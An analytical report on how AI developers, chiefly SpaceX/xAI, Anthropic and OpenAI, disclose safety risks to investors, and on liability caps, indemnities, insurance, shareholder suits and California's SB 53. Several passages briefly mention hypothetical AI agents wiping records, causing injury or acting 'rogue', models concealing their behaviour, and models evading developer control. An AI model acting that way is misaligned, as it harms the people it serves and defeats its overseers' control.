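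SpaceX is also fairly direct about what has already gone wrong. It discloses that regulators and law enforcement authorities are investigating allegations that people used its AI to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It names an inquiry that the Irish Data Protection Commission opened in February 2026 and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how several companies test chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX warns that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, "which has occurred in the past", but in that passage it doesn't name a country or say how long the loss lasted or how much revenue it lost. SpaceX kept this admission in its public filing after including the same words in a draft that a news agency had seen in April, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI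 imagery may hurt market access*.

SpaceX's risk factors start with a disclaimer that "references to past events are provided by way of example only" and that the company makes no representation about whether a given risk has already occurred. This makes the rest of the section harder to interpret. For example, SpaceX warns that the use of AI, including its own products, may result in unauthorised access to users' computer systems, but a reader can't tell from the warning whether or how often this has already happened.

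xAI did have a safeguard that SpaceX could have named. In January 2026 it said that it had begun to block requests for sexualised images of real people, and that it stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The second measure is also an access restriction, since what a user can do with Grok depends on where she is. SpaceX mentions neither in its warning about the looser modes, where it refers instead to features that regulators might force it to modify, restrict or discontinue.

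The omission may have been prudent. Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. If SpaceX had told investors that its blocks prevented such images, and the blocks then failed, buyers of the shares could have argued that the statement was untrue. SpaceX instead refers only to the "significant resources" it devotes to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, a claim that is very hard to disprove. Liability for false statements about safeguards thus also discourages companies from making specific statements, so "none" in the table's first column is poor evidence that a company has no safeguards.

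SpaceX writes that it may not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. It adds that third parties have already used such technology improperly, including for defamation, privacy violations, cyberattacks and threats to people's safety. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring currently misses some deployments. SpaceX's wording is vaguer because it leaves open whether any gap exists.

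SpaceX lists its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, among the assets that hackers might take, and classes them with source code as valuable intellectual property. That description makes sense for investors, since a thief could give a competitor the product of an expensive training run. Safety regulators would see a different risk. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, so theft would defeat most of the safeguards discussed so far at once. SpaceX also warns that competitors and "bad actors" could try to replicate its models by collecting their answers, and the consequences it describes are again commercial ones, lower prices and lost market share.

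*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. The filing also reported that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features each month, out of roughly 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined. An investor could use the user figures to estimate how many people a faulty filter might affect, but would still need to know how often the filter fails.

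Some investors did ask for more disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes a letter about xAI from SOC Investment Group. The quoted part concerns whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in what an asset is worth. A separate group of nonprofits warned in the week of the filing that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for SpaceX's shareholders. Existing accounting rules cover impairment, but no equivalent rule covers how a company reports its safety record.

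### Where a regulator can stop the product

SpaceX describes safeguards for its rockets and satellites more precisely than those for its chatbots. It tells investors that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to declare a mishap. It explains that after a mishap, SpaceX investigates, and the FAA approves the corrective actions and checks that the company has carried them out. Starship can fly again only once the agency finds that the fault does not affect public safety. For its satellites, SpaceX lists protections including radiation-hardened components, shielding and redundancy.

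One reason is probably the licence. A rocket company that fails a safety review cannot launch, and its revenue stops, so the review is almost by definition material to investors. The AI inquiries that SpaceX lists could end in fines or restrictions, but SpaceX does not have to clear any of them before releasing the next version of Grok. Rockets also fail in public, and a company gains little by being vague about an explosion that millions of people watched, whereas it may be the only party that knows its classifier was switched off. The first explanation suggests that licensing would make prospectuses more specific, and the second suggests that compulsory incident reports would.

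App stores already act as private gatekeepers for chatbots. SpaceX warns that Apple or Google could suspend or remove its apps if their content breaks the stores' guidelines. Reuters reported that US lawmakers had demanded this for Grok and X. The threat gives investors a reason to care about safeguards, but only against failures that Apple or Google notices and objects to.

China has gone further towards requiring official clearance before release. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service capable of shaping opinion. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, operate under these rules. Unlike an American developer, they can tell investors whether the authorities have accepted a filing for a particular product, and anyone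 can check that statement. Investors can learn little from it about misuse in the sense used here, however, because the assessment gives so much weight to content that the Chinese state prohibits, and a model could pass it and still help with a cyberattack.

### OpenAI before its prospectus

OpenAI's first well-known warning to investors was unlike anything in a normal prospectus. The company advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might never make a profit. It added that it was hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The warning was candid about how strange the project was, but it gave investors no information they could use to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

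By March 2026 OpenAI was disclosing risks to investors much as a company about to list would. It gave prospective investors in its latest funding round a document with sections on risks related to the transaction and to its business. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO* described the document, relaying a CNBC report. The passage that drew the most attention was about Microsoft, which supplies "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO* covered other risks in the document, including OpenAI's spending, its need for computing power, litigation with xAI and its corporate structure. None of these is a safety risk in the sense of harm to outsiders.

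OpenAI's spokesperson played down the Microsoft passage, telling CNBC that it was "a standard legal risk factor disclosure" and that similar language had been in place for years, according to Claw Times. That may be so, but the passage is still informative because it names the partner and what the partner provides. The spokesperson's description better fits the next sentence in OpenAI's document, where the company predicts harm to its "business, prospects, operating results and financial condition".

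On 8 June, a week after Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, quotes its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company was then valued at $852 billion. By early December, OpenAI planned to list in 2027 but still had not set a date, according to NTV's Turkish report *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* ("Revenue target missed. New instructions to staff") (2026).

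For now, OpenAI's safety warnings to investors are not public. The funding round that the March document accompanied had already raised $110 billion, more than the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its record public offering in November. Investors therefore put in the larger sum on the basis of a document that SEC staff did not review and that outsiders know only through a few quotations. The confidential draft will become public before the road show. If OpenAI changed its account of safeguards between March and the listing, only those who have the March document will be able to see how.

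NTV also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that going public would bring more scrutiny of the company's business metrics, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. He was writing about revenue, and the memo is not evidence that OpenAI intends to cut safety work. But research on whether a model conceals its behaviour may take longer than six months to produce results and may never bring in revenue. An investor reading OpenAI's prospectus would want to know whether the six-month target applies to such research.

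### One business among several

Because materiality depends on the company as a whole, the same safety failure can be material for one developer but not another. Suppose a government suspends a chatbot for three months and the developer loses $2 billion. That is 10% of annual revenue for a specialist with revenue of $20 billion, but only 0.5% for a group with revenue of $400 billion that also sells advertising, software and cloud computing. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta roughly resemble the larger group. Unlike Anthropic's lawyers, theirs could reasonably decide that a fault in one model's filter does not need its own paragraph.

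The comparison changes when the harm is very large. Suppose courts award victims $100 billion. If the developer is a specialist worth $30 billion, its shareholders lose $30 billion and the victims never receive most of the award. If the developer belongs to a group worth $3 trillion, the victims may be able to collect all of it, unless the group has kept its AI business in a subsidiary whose debts the parent need not pay. If they do collect it all, the group's shareholders lose more than three times as much as the specialist's, but only about 3% of their investment. A diversified company therefore has more money at stake in preventing a disaster, but it has less of a legal duty to discuss the risk because the loss would be a smaller share of its value.

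SpaceX falls between the two. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending and had an operating loss of $2.5 billion, so SpaceX could hardly present it as minor. However, a growing part of its AI income does not depend on Grok's safety. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, Hindustan Times reported from Anthropic's filing. That is about twice SpaceX's average monthly revenue in early 2026. SpaceX shareholders may therefore have more to lose from a safety failure at Anthropic than from one at xAI, if the failure reduces Anthropic's need for computing power.

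SpaceX's experience in Brazil is a good argument against treating AI safety as a small matter inside a large group. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, and the two companies were connected only through Musk. The damage from a misused AI model could likewise spread beyond a group's AI division. Reuters could not establish from the April draft whether action over Grok's images might shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. SpaceX sells internet access around the world, so a company-wide exclusion could cost its investors more than everything Grok earns.

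### Counting AI risk in annual reports

There are too many annual reports to read each one this closely, so researchers search them for keywords. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) used a program to search more than 30,000 annual reports on Form 10-K from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The program looked for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and recorded the section in which each one appeared. It found over 110,000 matches. The researchers checked 385 of these by hand, and only two were unrelated to AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the program missed, so their totals are probably a little low.

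The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share that mentioned AI in the business section grew much more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. Companies that mentioned AI anywhere also wrote more about it. Their average rose from about five sentences per report to more than nine.

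Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business section, or three in five of the companies that warned about AI. Some of these warnings are surely sincere, since a bank that builds no AI can still lose money to criminals who clone a customer's voice. But lawyers may have added others because other companies' lawyers had done so, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two kinds.

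To find out what the warnings were about, the researchers read 495 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies. Ten were the largest listed US technology firms, 20 were a random sample, and 20 had warned about AI for the first time that year without mentioning AI in their business section. About a tenth of the sentences did not describe a risk, leaving 444. Two researchers coded a sample independently, then agreed on four themes: legal, competitive, reputational and societal. For the societal theme, which covers harms such as fraud, cyberattacks and technical failures, they borrowed categories from other researchers' taxonomy, built from more than 60 earlier frameworks.

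Legal and competitive risks came up most often, as one would expect in documents for investors, although companies paid growing attention to societal risks. The researchers also judged many of the disclosures generic or short on detail about mitigation. This finding bears most directly on safeguards, but it also depends most on the researchers' judgement.

The large technology firms discussed AI even though it was only part of their business. They supplied 42% of the sentences, about 21 per company, compared with about nine per company in the random sample and five among the newcomers. So if the materiality argument is right, its effect should appear in what these firms leave out of their sentences on AI, and counting sentences can't show this.

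The study's more basic limit as a guide to frontier developers is that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX filed no annual reports with the SEC for those years, because none was a listed company. The sample therefore leaves out some of the companies whose models could do the most damage, while including thousands of businesses that only use AI or see it as a threat. The earlier studies it summarises have the same gap. Several came from law firms and consultancies, covered a single year and did not explain how they had chosen their keywords. Two academic studies went back further, one of them to 2010, but both stopped at 2023.

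### Length and information

A keyword count gives every matching sentence equal weight, but sentences differ greatly in how informative they are. One rough test is whether a sentence would still be true if a competitor's name replaced the company's. SpaceX's warning that AI can produce "hallucinatory" output would be true of any rival, but its statement that it has already lost access to markets because of inquiries into its products would not.

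The closing phrases of risk factors do especially badly on this test. Anthropic's warning about a rogue agent and SpaceX's warning about delays to Starship end with nearly the same list of harms, except that SpaceX adds "future prospects". OpenAI uses four similar items in its warning about a break with Microsoft. A program that looks for exact copies would miss the resemblance because each company changed the order or added a noun. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but that some parts still matter, so someone has to look for them.

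Investors learn little from boilerplate warnings because developers with weak safeguards and those with strong ones are about equally likely to print them. Suppose that half of all developers have weak safeguards, and that 95% of the weak ones and 90% of the strong ones warn that their safeguards may fail. An investor who reads the warning should raise her estimate that the developer is weak from 50% to about 51%. Ten more sentences from the same template would barely change her estimate, because a company that prints one tends to print them all.

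Now suppose that a developer discloses something specific, such as a filter that did not run for months, and that 10% of weak developers would make such a disclosure but only 1% of strong ones would. The investor's estimate of the chance that the developer is weak should rise from 50% to about 91%. If the developer stays silent, her estimate should fall only to about 48%, because most weak developers stay silent too. These percentages are invented, but candid developers will look much worse than silent ones wherever specific disclosures are rare and voluntary. Even a company with a fairly good record therefore has a reason to prefer the template.

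One way round this is to ask every developer the same questions. The academics who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index use 100 yes-or-no questions about what each developer has made public, including some about how people use its models and how it enforces its usage policy. A missing answer there is more informative than silence in a prospectus because readers can see that other developers answered. But the index gives credit for disclosure regardless of what it reveals, so a developer that published a terrible detection rate would score higher than one that kept an excellent rate private.

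Securities regulators have dealt with a similar issue in cybersecurity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review studies which found that companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance. Researchers still disagree about whether the additional text was any better. In 2023 the SEC went beyond guidance and adopted rules requiring companies to report how they manage and govern cyber risk. For AI, it had so far only asked companies to define what they mean by the term, describe risks specific to their business and substantiate their claims, none of which requires a developer to report how often its filter fails.

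## Where companies say their liability ends

When a filter fails and someone is hurt, who pays depends first on whether the injured person has a contract with the developer. A customer has accepted terms that limit what she can recover, while a bystander relies on tort law. Shareholders who lose money because the share price falls have rights under securities law, state corporate law and the company's charter. Anthropic told investors in its summary of risk factors that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

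### What customers agree to

Developers usually begin with a disclaimer. OpenAI tells consumers that its services may give "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" answers, which makes it harder for a user to argue later that OpenAI promised her accuracy. A cap works differently. It lets the customer bring a claim but limits what she can collect. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them, gives these caps:

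| Terms | Most the developer will pay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, business customers | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months of the user's payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, users | Twelve months of the user's payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google, Gemini API | Twelve months of payments, or a repeat of the service if Google prefers |

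State of AI, an unsigned online compilation, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, typically at 12 months' fees.

The liability caps depend on what the customer paid, not on how much damage a model could do. Someone who pays Anthropic $20 a month can recover at most $120, the total of six months' payments, however large her loss. Anthropic's business terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data, according to ConductAtlas. The exclusion and the cap protect both sides, but the customer is far more likely to suffer a large loss from a faulty model than Anthropic is from something the customer does.

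Customers must also follow the developer's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Anthropic lets consumers use its services only in countries it supports and only if they follow this policy. According to ConductAtlas's summary of one clause, Anthropic's business customers are responsible for third-party claims that arise from their data or their policy violations. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a measure of its current pace of sales, includes revenue from policy violators until Anthropic cuts them off.

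### Indemnities, capped and uncapped

The clause about policy violations is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Developers give indemnities too, mostly for copyright. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI covers API customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing. Anthropic introduced a similar indemnity in January 2024. According to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, it covers paid use that complies with Anthropic's terms and extends to claims about the data Anthropic used for training.

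These indemnities can cost a developer much more than its liability cap. The cap in OpenAI's business terms does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, or the customer's duty to pay its bills, according to ConductAtlas. If a customer pays OpenAI $1 million a year and a publisher wins $50 million from that customer over infringing output, OpenAI could owe the full $50 million. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also disclosed uncapped indemnities.

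Developers make their most generous promise about copyright rather than physical harm, probably for commercial reasons. A company that wants to publish what a model writes may refuse to buy without protection from copyright suits, and a developer can roughly estimate what such suits cost. A copyright indemnity would not help a hospital whose patient dies after a model misreads a chart.

### Who bears a $20 million loss

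Suppose a warehouse company pays a developer $1 million a year for an AI agent that runs its loading equipment, under a contract that caps liability at 12 months' fees. The developer is at fault when the agent wipes the company's records and lowers a lift at the wrong moment, injuring a visiting driver. The warehouse company loses $20 million, including $4 million to restore its systems and $16 million in lost profits. The driver's damages are $5 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault for the injury to the warehouse company and 40% to the developer.

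The exclusion of indirect losses removes $16 million of the warehouse company's $20 million loss from its claim. The cap then cuts the remaining $4 million to $1 million, so the company bears $19 million itself. The driver never agreed to the cap and can recover in full from both defendants. The final split of the driver's damages depends on whether the warehouse company followed the usage policy. If it had switched off a human check that the policy required, it might have to reimburse the developer's share.

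| Loss | If the customer followed the policy | If the customer broke the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's own $20 million | Developer $1 million, customer $19 million | Developer $1 million, customer $19 million |
| Driver's $5 million | Developer $2 million, customer $3 million | Customer $5 million |
| Total of $25 million | Developer $3 million, customer $22 million | Developer $1 million, customer $24 million |

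The cap might affect even the driver's claim. Some US states let an injured person collect the whole award from either defendant. If the driver collected all $5 million from the warehouse company, the company would ask the developer for $2 million, the developer's share of the fault, and the developer could reply that it had already paid up to the cap. If the warehouse company instead went bankrupt, its promise to reimburse the developer would be worth little.

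### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Contracts set out how the parties would divide a loss, but a court may not enforce those terms. Anthropic told investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims about what autonomous agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

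US courts generally uphold caps on liability between businesses, which can read the terms and buy insurance, but many states don't let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. This exception could become the main dispute in a serious case, because the cap might not apply if a customer proved that a developer had knowingly run a model without its filters.

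Courts protect consumers more than business customers. ConductAtlas considers Anthropic's $100 liability cap most open to challenge under EU and UK consumer law, and sees some risk in Australia and California too. In the UK, a business cannot use its consumer terms to limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. ConductAtlas has similar doubts about terms that make individual users pay Anthropic's legal fees, which a California court might find unconscionable, or too one-sided to enforce.

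The published terms also may not govern the largest accounts, because big customers can negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private. A bank that spends $500 million a year on a model, for example, has enough leverage to ask for a higher liability cap or a wider indemnity.

### Outsiders who signed nothing

The driver in the example would probably sue for negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused her injury. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the developer knew, so its own disclosures can be used against it. If one of Anthropic's agents deletes a customer's data, for example, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, because it warned investors of that risk.

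Product liability is often easier for the injured person, who does not always have to prove that anyone was careless. She can argue instead that the product had a defective design, usually by pointing to a safer alternative, or that it lacked an adequate warning. But product liability applies only to products, and nobody knows yet whether a model is one. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law. It also reports that Anthropic told investors that being classed as a "product" or a "service" could affect how much the company owes.

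Anthropic lists two further uncertainties, according to The Free Press Journal. One is whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which in the US have broad immunity for what their users post. A developer would struggle to claim that immunity for text its own model generated, but courts have not settled the point. The other is when an agent's action legally binds the person who deployed it. If an agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 10, the seller, the buyer and the developer could each plausibly argue that someone else should pay.

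Most US states follow some form of a rule that generally prevents people from recovering in negligence for financial loss alone, without injury or property damage. This limits the claims that outsiders can bring against an AI developer. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a payment network for two days and 50,000 shops lose $2,000 each. The shops would lose $100 million in total, but most would probably have no negligence claim against the developer. The same rule could bar claims for much of the harm that worries safety regulators.

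### Suits over deaths

Most of the suits that have tested these theories so far concern suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than ideas the chatbot expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other courts do not have to follow the Florida ruling.

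Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed it at length with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the product. It cited its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times.

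A defence based on the terms is weak when the user is a child, since minors can usually withdraw from contracts. It is also open to challenge when the user is an adult, because in product liability, misuse tends to excuse the manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that prohibits a particular use has plainly foreseen that use. The defence is stronger as an argument about causation, since a user who worked hard to defeat a safeguard may bear much of the responsibility for what followed. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that people have used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence despite its safeguards, so it may face the same dispute.

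The terms protect a company even less against claims involving someone who never used the model. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about his mother. OpenAI could argue that the son's illness and actions caused her death, but not that she had accepted a usage policy.

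### New liability rules

Legislators have answered some of the open questions, though more clearly in Europe than in the US.

| Rule | Status | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Enacted; covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Treats software, including AI, as a product and stops makers from excluding liability to injured people by contract |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn by the European Commission in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in AI cases |
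| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Lets people injured by violations of the state's companion chatbot rules sue |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Introduced in September 2025 | Would treat AI systems as products under federal law |

California's AB 316 removes only one defense, that the AI acted by itself. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still dispute causation or blame someone else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has taken a similar view of agents that supposedly "break loose", according to The Free Press Journal. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody expected.

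### Shareholders' rights to sue

Shareholders have separate claims. They can sue under Section 11 over false statements in a registration statement, and can sue directors for mismanaging the company. The company's charter and bylaws may determine where they bring those claims and whether they can bring them together.

A forum clause names the courts where shareholders must sue. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a Delaware company may require shareholders to bring Section 11 claims in federal court, so the company doesn't have to defend the same case in several states. An arbitration clause restricts shareholders much more, because it sends the dispute to a private arbitrator and usually prevents them from suing as a group. If 10,000 investors lose $400 each and a case costs $200,000 to bring, none of them would sue alone, although together they have lost $4 million. Arbitration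 is also usually confidential, so the public might never see the evidence.

For decades the SEC discouraged companies from going public if they required shareholders to arbitrate claims against them. It dropped its opposition in September 2025, so state law now matters more. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, which changed its law in 2025 to require that shareholders be able to bring such claims in at least one court in the state. Lawyers widely read this as ruling out compulsory arbitration. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which has no equivalent rule. Texas also lets a listed company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion, more than almost any investor holds.

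Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh profit against other interests, including Anthropic's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In a listed Delaware company, the shareholders who bring such a suit must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation given in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would be far easier to meet.

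But the duty is weak once a suit reaches court. Directors satisfy it if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary sound judgement could approve. A board that read the test results, debated them and released the model anyway would probably win. Delaware lets only stockholders sue under this provision, so people injured by the model cannot, even though the directors must consider their interests.

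The stronger claim may be one available against any Delaware board. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee a risk central to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier developer's board that never asked about misuse could face a similar suit. The Standard reports that Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. That should make such a claim against its directors harder to win. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people its product harmed.

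Disclosure can also protect a company against complaints about who controls it. The Legal 500 reports that the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust alone, and that a later draft added the founders' voting share. Investors in Cloudflare and Meta have sued in Delaware over attempts to strengthen or preserve founder control after those companies went public. Anthropic's prospectus discloses the founders' 50.1% voting share on its cover, so people who buy the shares will have trouble claiming later that control was taken from them.

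### What insurance covers

A company's ability to pay a successful claim depends on its insurance. Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as the National Law Review quotes it. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

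These losses are hard to insure partly because they are large and partly because they could happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that one flaw causes a total loss at all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion at once, about once a century. It would need to keep $10 billion available at all times and charge for holding it.

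Developers appear to have little insurance cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. Anthropic has much more cash than any insurer is likely to offer it in cover. Its filing, as quoted by thezvi, shows $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. This money is probably the best protection for people Anthropic might harm, but the company hasn't reserved it for them. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which cannot be cancelled. If it went bankrupt, injured people would probably have to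 compete with its suppliers for whatever was left.

Anthropic has already had one large claim that its insurance did not fully cover. Authors sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The Decoder reports that Anthropic paid part of the settlement with its own money. The settlement equals about 1% of the cash and investments Anthropic held a year later, so the case shows that insurance can fail to fully cover losses far smaller than catastrophic ones. It is weaker evidence about safety failures, because the claim arose from how Anthropic obtained its data and not from anything Claude did.

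According to Sellers, Anthropic also expects to pay more for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers against claims such as shareholder suits. The cost matters for disclosure because the people it covers sign the registration statement, and good candidates may refuse to join a board that cannot insure them.

Most businesses that use AI have relied on ordinary insurance policies written before insurers considered AI. A general liability policy that doesn't mention AI might well cover the warehouse company's $3 million share of the driver's damages. Insurers have started to exclude such claims. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That total (about 48 per state) probably counts many identical forms more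 than once, since insurers file state by state. It also doesn't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers could apply to AI claims.

Small differences in wording could decide who pays the driver. An exclusion of claims "for" AI-generated output might not apply to her claim, which is for a crushed leg, but an exclusion of claims "arising out of" such output probably would, because the agent's command started the lift. Insurers also sell AI-specific policies, but some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose decisions the policyholder cannot explain. Excluding unexplained decisions could remove most of the cover, given that Anthropic says developers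 "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". If the warehouse company has no cover and few assets, the driver has more reason to pursue the developer.

### When a warning becomes a recorded liability

A company can disclose a risk factor without recording a liability on its balance sheet. US accounting rules require it to record a loss from a lawsuit or similar claim only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company must describe it in the notes to its accounts and either estimate the possible loss or range of loss, or state that it cannot. If the chance of a loss is remote, the company generally doesn't have to disclose it.

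These thresholds can hide large expected losses. A developer with a 30% chance of losing a $1 billion suit has an expected loss of $300 million, but it records nothing because the loss is not probable. The rules give no percentage for "probable", although accountants often treat it as about 70% or higher. If the chance rises to 80% and the likely cost is between $200 million and $900 million, with no figure in that range more likely than another, the developer records only the $200 million minimum.

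Before the ruling on pirated books in its copyright case, Anthropic could reasonably have regarded a loss as possible but impossible to estimate. Once it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the loss was certain enough to record and the amount was known. It could record any payment it expected from insurers only as a separate asset, and only if recovery was probable. SpaceX's reserve of more than $500 million for litigation is more informative than its warnings about lawsuits, because a company should record such a reserve only for losses it considers probable.

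Most of the safety failures that Anthropic describes fall far short of this point. If nobody has made a claim, a company doesn't even have to mention the potential loss in its accounts unless it thinks a claim is probable and could succeed. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its filter, fixes it and hears from no victims may have nothing to record, even if the flaw helped someone plan an attack that hasn't happened yet.

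## Reports that safety laws require

Unlike accounting rules, safety laws require developers to report certain risks and incidents whether or not anyone has made a claim. As of December 2026, two such laws apply. The European Union's AI Act duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois postponed its most demanding duties, including annual audits, until 2028.

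### Who must report under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sorts developers by computing power and revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" and must make most of the reports if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

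Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

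This definition leaves out most of the harms that have reached the courts so far. One teenager's suicide to which a chatbot contributed is far below the threshold of 50 people. An attack in which criminals use a model to shut down a payment network and cost shops $100 million is also excluded, both because the loss is too small and because humans are directing the attack. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without reporting the kinds of misuse most likely to lead to lawsuits.

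### What California developers must publish

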